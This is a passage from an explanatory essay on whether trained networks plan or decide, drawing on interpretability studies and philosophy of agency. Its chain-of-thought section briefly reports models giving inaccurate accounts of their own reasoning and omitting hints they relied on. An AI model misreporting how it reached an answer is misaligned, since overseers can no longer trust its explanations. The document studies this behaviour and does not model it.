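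The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. This looks like evaluation, but Bush and colleagues relied on examples rather than a measured test.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. The network stores its plan in "path channels", grids with one unit for each square of the board. If the unit for a square is highly active in a "right" channel, a box on that square will go right. The network extends routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route reaches a wall, a negative number appears at the end of the route, spreads back along it and erases it. The weights that extend a route encode where each push would move a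 box, so the network predicts results in a limited way.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first, the network represented both routes as active. The channels for different directions suppress each other, so the slightly stronger route soon shut down the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active, which shows that the network selects between them through this suppression.

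The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects a box to its target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. It doesn't add up the penalties along each route. Each step lowers the player's reward by 0.1 during training, but the activity in the path channels doesn't reflect a route's length. The network does reject a route that would run into a wall, so its choice depends on where a route leads. It resembles a chess program that stops at the first good enough move. It is the clearest case here of a trained network that selects among alternatives by their predicted results, though it only predicts whether a route will work.

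The study also shows a weakness of probes. Researchers tried to make the player take a different action by changing the channels that track its movement, and succeeded 53 per cent of the time. They succeeded only 21 per cent of the time when they instead used a probe trained to predict the same movement. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the earlier probes had also picked up channels that tend to be active at the same time as the ones that track movement.

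### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one token at a time, looks for a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

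When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading up to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The new line ended with that word in 70 per cent of cases, and the model usually changed the rest of the line to suit it. A poem about moonlight, for example, ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the same change at any other point did not affect the last word.

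Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore represented a future word and at least one alternative to it, and used the word to write the line. It is less clear how the model settled on one of them. The rhyme activated both words, but the experiment did not show that the model predicted how a line ending in each would turn out and selected the better one. With this method, the researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, and they chose their published examples from cases where the method worked.

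Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word and shapes the words that come before it. They tested this on Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is correct only if "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion weights usually got "an" right. Removing the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely in sentences where a model had correctly written it, and making those features five times as active helped in sentences where the model had failed. So these models plan one word ahead, but with rhyming couplets even the large models seldom shaped a line to suit its last word.

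Probes alone can make a model seem to plan more than it does. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied models from three families and found that in the largest of each, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activity there with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new line followed the other poem's rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, so those two models don't use the rhyme information present at the line break. They seem to look back at the last word of the first line when they need the rhyme, since changing the activity at that word did change it.

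Size does not fully explain the difference, because the Llama model has more than twice as many weights as Gemma-3-27B. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), steering at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Signs of the rhyme at the line break | Does changing activity there change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes, in about half of poems | yes, in 70% of cases |
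| Gemma-3-27B | yes | yes, up to 63% |
| Gemma2 9B | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | almost never |
| Llama-3.1-70B | yes | almost never |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no clear sign | no |

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a failed attempt to repeat the Anthropic experiment on small open models. Across 8,640 new lines, no change made at the line break altered the rhyme, but the same changes did when made just before the model wrote the rhyming word. The model in the original experiment is hundreds of times larger, so the result may mean only that small models improvise. Alternatively, the small models might plan in a form that the tools could not detect.

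It is uncertain how far this extends beyond poetry. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a search for similar planning in computer code and cooking texts. The method needs distinct features for each possible plan, and small models had them for rhymes but not for these other subjects. The models may still plan in code and cooking texts in a way this method can't detect.

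### Does written reasoning settle the answer?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In principle, a model could use this text to make a comparison that its layers don't make. For example, before deciding whether to search the web, it could write down what would happen if it did and if it didn't, and its later tokens could depend on both predictions. But if the answer was fixed before the reasoning began, the text would only justify it.

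*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe for testing this with yes/no questions. Researchers record the model's activity just before it starts reasoning. They average the activity over questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and subtract the average over those it answers "no". The more closely the activity for a new question resembles this difference, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The options appear in random order, so the probe can't succeed by detecting whether the model will write "A" or "B".

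Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, meaning an outside program. The prediction was often correct even before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the model towards the opposite choice changed its decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new choice. Where decisions flipped easily, the model's early activity evidently had a strong influence on both the choice and the reasons it gave. Where only 7 per cent flipped, the model could mostly override the activity that the probe had detected.

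Other evidence suggests that a model's account of its reasoning can be unreliable. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had instead estimated the sum and worked out the last digit in parallel. The model gave that explanation after answering, but reasoning written before an answer can also leave things out. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a test in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it only 25 to 39 per cent of the time.

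There is also evidence that writing out its reasoning helps a model reach its answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models after each step of their reasoning and asked for an answer immediately. After the first step, the models could correctly answer fewer than 4 per cent of the questions they eventually got right. Accuracy then rose gradually as they wrote more. Yet when a model was given finished reasoning to read, it tended to copy the answer stated there rather than follow the steps. The text can therefore matter much more while a model is writing it than once it is complete.

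Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found both patterns within the same reasoning traces. They measured each answer's probability after every step. Typically, the model made several passing guesses and then settled on a confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The remaining steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping the model once it had settled shortened its reasoning by up to 55 per cent with little effect on accuracy. These results suggest that the model had not settled on its answer from the beginning, but that much of the later text played no part in the choice.

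How early a model seems to commit also depends on how researchers measure commitment. A probe may be able to read the final answer while the model would still give a different one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a model as committed only once it would give the correct answer if asked directly, and would keep giving it at every later point. In the paper's arithmetic tasks, this usually happened only near the end of the reasoning.

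A probe can also detect what the model is about to write rather than what it will finally answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined 432 moments when a model working on a multiple-choice question was about to mention an option it would not finally choose. In 79 per cent of these cases the probe identified the option about to appear, but it identified the final answer in only 30 per cent, no better than guessing. The paper treats this result cautiously because the probe scored 43 per cent in a check with scrambled labels, where it should have been right about a third of the time. The score was too high because models tend to go through options in order. The same experiment did not find the early answers that Boppana and colleagues (2026) had reported in larger models, though it used a weaker probe.

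These findings may be compatible because the tasks differ. The question alone may contain enough information to determine whether a model needs a tool, but a long calculation requires intermediate results that the model doesn't have until it writes them down. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the studies also used different models and measures.

The text a model writes can determine its answer even if the model compares no consequences. In a long sum, for instance, the written steps contain digits but no options. A more direct test would be to change a prediction in the text before the model chooses. Suppose the model has written that a web search would probably find nothing, and a researcher changes this to say that the search would probably find the answer. If the model then searches, and changes to irrelevant sentences don't have the same effect, its choice depends on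 the predicted result. If it still doesn't search, the prediction may have had as little influence as the costs in the bank's printed report.

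## Does it matter that the rule was learned and not written?

A programmer who writes "if the applicant has a past default, refuse" has settled every such case before anyone applies. Nobody settles a trained network's cases in advance, because training finds the weights. In 2017 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this way of programming "Software 2.0". The philosopher Daniel Rothschild summarises the idea as a shift from writing explicit code to specifying an objective and having training search for the program. One might conclude that the network itself decides, because no programmer settled the case beforehand.

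The fact that nobody wrote a network's rule doesn't mean the network chose it. Nobody chose a river's course either, and we don't conclude that the river did. Anyone who thinks learning matters has to explain what it adds, and the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to do so in *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

### What triggers a behaviour and what set it up

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a visit to a friend's house. As the day gets warmer, the garage door opens, because the heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. Dretske calls the rise in temperature the triggering cause. It doesn't explain why the thermostat is wired to the garage door instead of the furnace. The structuring cause is whatever led the friend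 to wire it this way, perhaps to let the dog out in warm weather or as a joke, and it explains why this trigger has this effect.

In the bank's if-statement, an applicant's record triggers the refusal, but the rule is there because the programmer believed that past defaulters are a bad risk. An ordinary thermostat is similar. Its strip bends with the temperature, and an engineer connected it to the furnace for that reason, which required the engineer to know what the bending indicated.

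Dretske thought learning could do this without an engineer. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already occurs reliably when the light is on, and in that sense indicates the light. At first this state doesn't cause the rat to press the lever. Because pressing brings food only when the light is on, the state gradually comes to cause pressing. For Dretske, the state then has the function of indicating the light, which makes it a simple belief, and the rat presses the lever partly because of what it believes.

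Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions for an output to be an action on this theory. The system must have an internal state that is correlated with some feature of the environment, it must learn to produce the output when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. A thermostat meets only the first condition, because it doesn't learn.

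### One training step

Whether a network meets these conditions depends on what its weights respond to during training. Suppose the bank trains its single unit, starting from the original weights. It replaces the yes/no output with a smooth one, p = 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), and treats p as the probability that the applicant will repay. After each old loan record, a standard training rule adjusts every weight:

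change in weight = step size × (outcome − p) × input

The outcome is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not. The bias changes as if it were a weight whose input is always 1.

The next record might be of someone who earned 40,000, had a past default and repaid the loan. The sum is −1, so p is 0.27 and the error is 0.73. With a step size of 0.01, the update is:

| | Input | Old value | Change | New value |
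|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for income (in tens of thousands) | 4 | 0.5 | +0.029 | 0.529 |
| Weight for past default | 1 | −2 | +0.007 | −1.993 |
| Bias | 1 | −1 | +0.007 | −0.993 |

The unit now gives the same person a probability of 0.30. If this person had never defaulted, the input for defaults would have been 0 and its weight would not have changed. So only the records of past defaulters change that weight. It rises when one of them repays and falls when one doesn't, and it settles when the unit's predictions for them match, on average, how often they repay.

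If someone shuffled the default column so that it no longer showed who had defaulted, the weight would end up near zero. The correlation between the input and real defaults therefore helps to explain why the trained unit counts defaults against people, as Dretske's theory requires. A programmer wrote the training rule, as a deflationist may point out, but didn't need to know whether past defaults matter, because the records determined that.

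However, the update is based on comparing a prediction with a recorded outcome, not on anything the unit causes. It would be the same if the bank had never acted on the unit's predictions.

### Adapting to different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule a system uses to select an action from what it has observed. A firm fits the definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

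Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. Its chances of finding the cheese are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two figures swap, and a mouse that discovers this over repeated trials should start going left. Kenton and colleagues can also test why the mouse wants to reach a particular square. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it should stop adapting to changes in the ice, which would show that it wanted to reach the square only to get the cheese.

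If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers, who do all the adapting in this case, would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

If a network is still learning a video game by trial and error and two buttons swap functions, the training procedure will shift its weights until it presses the other button. The network can't adapt without the procedure, so the two adapt together. In an "actor-critic" design, only one part of the learner adapts to the world directly. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. When an action starts to have different effects, the critic revises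 its predictions, and the actor changes only because those predictions have changed. Kenton and colleagues accept both a detailed description of this system as two agents and a coarser description of it as one.

Once engineers freeze the weights, the network will generally keep pressing the old button until someone retrains it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the frozen network generally is not. By their criterion, the thermostat is not an agent either, although it was designed rather than trained.

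A frozen language model can be an exception. If a user writes in the prompt that two buttons on a website have swapped functions, the model may press the other one, although no weight has changed and no engineer has intervened. The network itself does the adapting, though it got that ability from training. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the definition from Kenton and colleagues and calls this contextual adaptation. It contrasts this with a robotic gripper that updates the settings of its own policy when part of it stops responding properly.

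One could object that the model followed a single fixed policy throughout, and that the sentence about the buttons was just another input. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something counts as a decision depends on which variables the analyst includes. The same choice arises for the bank's program that compares the expected costs of lending and refusing. When a clerk enters a new cost of default, that program starts lending to people it used to refuse. If the language model adapts, so does this program, even though a programmer wrote every line of it. A program therefore doesn't have to be learned to be sensitive to the effects of its actions, and learning doesn't guarantee that sensitivity.

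A definition of an agent can also leave out how the machine came to exist. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), for example, bases its definition on whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a problem it is solving.

### Learning from rewards

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak, because an image classifier can meet them. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern in its activity correlates with pandas, and training linked that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal. It performs a function, but that doesn't make it an agent, since a heart also performs a function and isn't one.

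Butlin's alternative relies on reinforcement learning. During training, AlexNet received the correct answer for each picture, and its own answers didn't affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its output affects the situation it faces next. To do well, it has to learn which outputs lead to situations where it can get more reward.

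One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the total future reward from each action. After every action, it moves the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate available in the new situation. The difference between them is

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward, Q(s, a) is the old estimate for action a in situation s, and Q(s′, a′) is the best estimate in the next situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

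Suppose a bank uses this method to train a program that deals with students. The program can charge a fee, which earns 1 and drives the student away, or offer a free account, which earns nothing. A student with a free account later takes out a mortgage, which earns 10. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update covers half the difference. The first time the program offers a free account, the estimate for that action stays at 0. The mortgage then earns 10, so its estimate rises to 5. The second time, the difference for the free account is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for charging a fee can never exceed 1, so the program is now more likely to offer the free account, which earns nothing itself but leads to the mortgage.

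For Butlin, an agent produces its outputs because it has been through a learning process that is sensitive to the effects of those outputs. DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, qualifies as an agent, and AlexNet does not. Butlin also holds that DQN remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because that learning process still explains its outputs. Kenton and colleagues would generally deny that the frozen network is an agent.

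The two accounts also disagree about systems that learn from rewards but face the same situation every time. A loan program that learned from the profit on each loan would be an example if its answers had no effect on who applied next. Butlin says such systems are not generally agents, because they have no later situations to steer towards. The mouse on the ice starts from the same square in every trial, so a program that learned only this task would meet the definition in *Discovering Agents* but not Butlin's.

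Butlin denies that language models are agents if they have only learned to predict the next word of existing text, because during that training their outputs don't affect their later inputs. But many models also go through reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of a long answer. Each token the model produces then affects its later inputs, and the reward depends on the whole sequence. Such models seem to meet Butlin's conditions for agency.

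### Does the history still matter?

Suppose engineers record what DQN does in every situation and train a second network to copy those examples. Butlin accepts that the second network could behave exactly like DQN, but denies that it is an agent, because its training rewarded it for matching the examples and not for what its moves led to. Nobody could tell the two apart by playing against them or, if their weights happened to match, by inspecting them.

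The philosopher Kirk Ludwig finds this dependence on the past implausible in people. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993), he imagines that we become convinced someone has existed for only five minutes. He thinks we would still explain this person's actions by their reasons, although they have never learned anything. Butlin, by contrast, accepts that a perfect replica of an adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

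Dennett raised a related objection in 1991, asking why the link between an internal state and a behaviour must be learned when evolution or design could also produce it. Butlin mentions the reply that plants and simple devices would then count as agents, but finds this reply unsatisfying and grants Dretske the point for the sake of argument. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) suggests that engineers could preload a machine with states that would come to represent things once the machine was in use.

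An alternative is to look for agency in what a system can do now. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines it as the ability to model what different actions would lead to. Butlin objects that accounts based on present reasoning have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. This seems hasty, because we can distinguish the two by what they compute, without appealing to their histories. DQN estimates the future reward from each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate, much as Greedy John compares two sums of money, whereas AlexNet only estimates which label fits.

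Ludwig also objects that, on Dretske's account, a brain state acquires the job of indicating a light only once it already causes the rat to press the lever. So the job can't have made the state cause the pressing; the earlier correlation did. This is a serious problem for Dretske's account of belief, but less of one for the distinction between triggering and structuring causes. The old loan records still explain the unit's weight for defaults, whether or not the unit believes anything.

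But a structuring cause explains a general pattern better than a single event. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics complained that Dretske had explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, but not how a particular mental state causes a particular movement. An applicant with a past default can learn from the old records why the unit counts defaults against people. But today's refusal comes from multiplying by −2, and the result would be the same if someone had typed in the −2 by hand.

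### Learned trees and hand-set weights

People can in fact set weights by hand, and decision trees can be learned from data. Suppose the bank has records of 100 loans, of which 20 were not repaid. A program that grows a tree tries out possible first tests and counts how many mistakes each would leave if every branch predicted its more common outcome:

| First test | If yes | If no | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
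| Past default? | 12 of 20 failed to repay | 8 of 80 failed to repay | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Income below 30,000? | 10 of 40 failed to repay | 10 of 60 failed to repay | 10 + 10 = 20 |

The program puts the past-default test first and repeats the procedure on each branch. (Practical versions use finer measures than a count of mistakes.) The test is there because past defaults are correlated with failure to repay, just as in the trained unit, and not because anyone chose it. Training also determined the breakpoints in the five-line program that Aytekin extracted from a network for x², which consists entirely of if-statements.

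Conversely, a person chose the bank unit's original weights, and logic gates built from units need no training either. All four combinations exist:

| | Written by a person | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | the bank's original rule | a tree grown from old loans |
| Neural network | units set up as logic gates | the digit recogniser |

Whether a rule was learned or written doesn't separate neural networks from conditional logic. EU law draws a similar distinction, between systems that infer and rules that only people have defined. If learning were what made a system able to decide, some sets of if-statements would decide and some neural networks would not, because an algorithm can learn if-statements and a person can set a network's weights by hand.

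Knowing that a rule was learned helps explain its mistakes. If the bank's records come from years when jobs were easy to find, both the learned tree and the trained network will probably approve too many people in a recession. A programmer's rule is more likely to go wrong where the programmer was misinformed. But if a programmer happens to write exactly the tree that the bank's training program produced, the two copies will treat every applicant alike unless one is changed or continues to learn. If past defaulters begin to repay more reliably, and the bank still lends to a few of them, a copy that is still learning can start to approve them, while the other will go on refusing.

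## Is a system a decision-maker if treating it as one predicts it best?

Someone playing chess against a computer rarely knows whether a programmer wrote its rules or training produced them. The player can still predict many of its moves by asking what a good player would do in the same position. Dennett built a theory on this kind of prediction, and it suggests a way to test whether a system makes decisions without considering its history or internal structure.

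In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's parts and follows the currents through its circuits. From the design stance, one reads the program and assumes every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, one assumes the computer has certain goals and information, and predicts it will make the most rational move given both.

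Only the physical stance can predict a breakdown, such as the machine not replying because nobody has plugged it in. But nobody could calculate a chess move from the machine's electrical currents, and Dennett thought the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for their designers to predict from the program. The intentional stance gives an answer quickly, but that answer can be wrong if the program has a weakness that a rational player would lack, or if the person predicting plays too badly to find the best move.

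Dennett calls anything that we can predict in this way an intentional system, but only in relation to the strategy someone uses to predict it. The same computer can be an intentional system for its opponent and a physical object for whoever repairs it. Dennett sets aside whether the computer really has beliefs, because calling them beliefs or stored information doesn't change the prediction. He adds that anyone may refuse to take the intentional stance toward the computer, but must then "accept its checkmates".

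One could say that a system decides if treating it as a rational pursuer of goals predicts its behavior better than any other description we can manage. A chess computer passes this test, but a falling stone does not. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that if we said the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it falls along a parabola and not some other curve, whereas Newton's laws predict the curve directly.

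### The thermostat's three beliefs

A thermostat is harder to classify. McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that thermostats have beliefs, long before he proposed that choosing means comparing results. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gives it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs.

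The philosopher John Searle found McCarthy's claim absurd. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, Searle ranks it among his favourite exaggerated claims about computers and recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed.

McCarthy agreed that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and admitted that he was partly trying to provoke. But he found the idea useful when the upstairs of his house became too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was. Neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller had tried to shut off the water, but a valve was stuck. Sorting the possible faults into false beliefs and failed attempts helped to find the problem and required no knowledge of how any of the thermostats measured temperature. McCarthy notes that the three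 beliefs fit all thermostats, even though thermostats use many mechanisms.

McCarthy also wanted to ascribe only as many beliefs as were needed to account for a machine's behaviour, so a stone gets none. Complexity alone isn't enough to justify ascribing beliefs. A car is more complicated than a thermostat, but he found it hard to say what a car believes. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), he conceded that people wouldn't need a concept of belief if thermostats were the only things to explain, just as they wouldn't need a concept of number if they only dealt with zero and one. The concept becomes useful when a machine is too complicated for its users to understand physically.

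### Two descriptions of equal length

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the boundary because two descriptions of it are about equally simple. One is a rule to start heating if the temperature is below the setting, and the other is a goal of keeping the temperature close to the setting.

They turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. They call a system a "device" when we describe it by how its outputs depend on its inputs, as an if-statement does. They call it an "agent" when we describe it by a function that it optimises, meaning a score for what happens, and assume that it picks the actions that make the score high. Any system can be described in both ways, so they ask which description accounts better for what an observer has seen it do:

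P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability that an agent would have behaved this way, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. D is the same probability for a device, averaged over all the input-output rules the observer considers. The formula is Bayes' rule, with equal prior probabilities for agent and device.

To take these averages, the observer has to say how plausible each goal and each rule was beforehand. One method, based on description length, is to write each as a computer program and give it a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a longer description has to predict better to end up with the same weight as a shorter one.

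Suppose that the thermostat's rule takes 40 bits to write and its goal takes 42, and that both predict its behaviour perfectly. Leaving all other descriptions aside, the probability that it is an agent is

2^(−42) / (2^(−40) + 2^(−42)) = 0.2

If the two descriptions were equally long, the formula would give 0.5. The choice of programming language could easily create a two-bit difference, so the formula doesn't settle whether a thermostat is a decision-maker.

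### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The researchers chose the triangle's path, and their program inferred from the path alone whether the triangle was better described as a device or an agent.

A device in this maze reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 possible situations. A rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules, about 280 trillion. There are only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and an agent with a goal takes the shortest route to it. Both kinds of system may make mistakes at some unknown rate. The results were:

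| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | device | over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

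The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" covers everything the second triangle does, though an observer might say that it wants to avoid walls. Avoiding walls was also not among the four goals. The fourth triangle counts as an agent despite its detours because the blue balloon was hard to reach, and simple reactions would probably not have led it there.

Both descriptions fit the random triangle badly, though the device description fits slightly better. The formula allows only these two options, so it gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, where a person would say "neither".

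### A player that only reacts

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best go players in 2016, combined a search program with a policy network, as Leela does. The policy network plays at a high level even without the search. Orseau and colleagues regard it as entirely reactive, because it goes straight from a position to a move, but also as a strong case for the intentional stance. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the intentional description, "it wants to win at go", is only a few words long.

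By McCarthy's criterion, a system that only reacts doesn't choose, however well it plays. Suppose that AlphaGo's network only reacts, though it may do more, since Leela's policy network looks ahead in hard chess positions. A defender of McCarthy could point out that changing the rules would reveal the difference between reacting and choosing, as it does with the tic-tac-toe table. If the player with less territory won, the network would go on surrounding territory and lose.

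Orseau and colleagues could answer that the network's goal was always to win by the usual rules. An opponent who assumes this will predict the network well in ordinary games, and gains nothing from knowing whether it compares moves. The disagreement is therefore partly about which predictions matter, because an engineer who wants to use the network for a new game needs to know what happens inside it, and would be misled by the assumption that it wants to win.

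A second difficulty is that the two descriptions of the network don't predict the same things. The weights can be used to predict every move exactly, including the mistakes, while from the goal we can only expect a good move. Suppose that the network always plays its top move, that a good player who assumes it wants to win gives its actual move a probability of one in four on average, and that writing down the weights takes 10 million bits. The goal description then needs 2 more bits per move than the weights do, so it remains the better description for 5 million moves, or roughly 50,000 games. The intentional stance is therefore better for anybody who plays the network a few hundred times, but over enough games the mechanical description would score better under the formula.

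The goal description is also short partly because it leaves out the work of finding the actions that achieve the goal. "It wants to win" lets someone predict a move only if they can work out which moves win. In the maze, a computer can find the best route to each balloon in an instant, and the formula doesn't count this computation against the agent description. In go, though, nobody can find the best move in every position.

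### How much depends on the observer

Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability, and their maze shows how much it can depend on the observer's assumptions. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards the green one before reaching it. Given the same steps, an agent was the better description by about 700 trillion to 1 if the observer allowed for agents that occasionally change their goals, but a device was better by about a trillion to 1 if the observer assumed that an agent never does.

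Assumptions about devices matter as much. Imagine that the triangle takes ten steps to the right along an empty corridor, and that this is the quickest way to the red balloon and to no other. Under the formulas in *Agents and Devices*, the probability of this behaviour is

agent: 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44

device: 6 / (11 × 12 × 13) = 1/286

The 1/4 is the chance that the agent's goal is the red balloon. The 1/11 is the chance of ten correct steps out of ten if every error rate is equally likely beforehand. The figure for devices is the chance of ten identical reactions if every mixture of the four moves is equally likely beforehand. The odds are 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent, a probability of 0.87. The same calculation would give the same probability for a puck sliding along the ice towards the balloon.

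Another observer might expect a device to have one fixed reaction to an empty corridor, with a single error rate like the agent's. The chance that this reaction is "go right" is 1/4, and the chance of ten correct reactions is 1/11. The probability of the triangle's moves if it is a device is then also 1/44, so the probability that it is an agent falls to 0.5, even though nothing about the triangle has changed.

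A deeper problem arises if the observer counts every possible computer program as a device. One of those programs takes any goal and works out the best action for it. "Run that program with the goal of winning at go" is then a device too, and its description is longer than the agent's only by the length of the program. So the agent description of AlphaGo's network can never be shorter than the best device description by more than this fixed amount, however many weights the network has. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count against a device that has to work everything out. But the penalty doesn't apply to agents' calculations, so almost everything may then look like an agent. Their remedy is to count the length of an agent's goal twice, and the choice of two is hard to justify except by the classifications it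 produces.

Whether this is a defect depends on what kind of fact agency is. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter that observers can only guess at. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which may depend on who is judging. Someone who takes the second view of deciding can accept that two reasonable observers disagree about the triangle. But an applicant who asks whether anything at the bank decided to refuse the loan will probably want the same answer for everyone.

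### One system, many goals

An observer who takes the intentional stance must still decide which goal to attribute to the system, and behaviour is usually consistent with more than one. For example, a mouse that runs to the right may want cheese and believe it is on the right, or may want to avoid cheese and believe it is on the left.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system can be described as rationally pursuing a goal, although the description may be trivial. Such a description consists of an imaginary environment, which represents what the system believes about its surroundings, and an event that counts as success. It fits if the system acts in the way most likely to bring about success at least once. A system that moves at random, for example, is perfectly rational if we give it a goal that none of its actions can affect.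 They also prove that a system's behaviour is the only optimal one under some such description if and only if the system is deterministic, so the bank's if-statement meets this stricter condition too.

They call their approach "as-if" agency. They ask what it means to treat a thermostat as an agent and leave open whether a true agent would need something more. In their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether agents can be separated from non-agents by defining a clear class of each and checking which one the behaviour fits. They regard mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two explanations of the same behaviour, not rival hypotheses. If they are right, Bayes' rule is the wrong tool, because it divides probability between hypotheses that can't both be true.

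A partial reply is to compare the length of the goal description with the length of the rule. We can say that the bank's if-statement "wants" to refuse everyone with a past default or an income below 30,000 and to approve everyone else, but that goal restates the rule and is just as long. The theorem shows that the existence of a goal description is no evidence of deciding, but a description much shorter than the rule might still be evidence.

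*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* tries to narrow the choice of interpretation by looking inside the system. An interpretation must assign a belief to every internal state, and when new information arrives, the next state must stand for the belief that Bayes' rule would give. The system must also take the best action given its beliefs and goal. The beliefs may be false, as long as they change consistently. This rules out many interpretations that would fit the behaviour alone, but it requires full knowledge of the machine's internal states. It also requires exact Bayesian updating, which excludes systems that update their beliefs only roughly, as people do.

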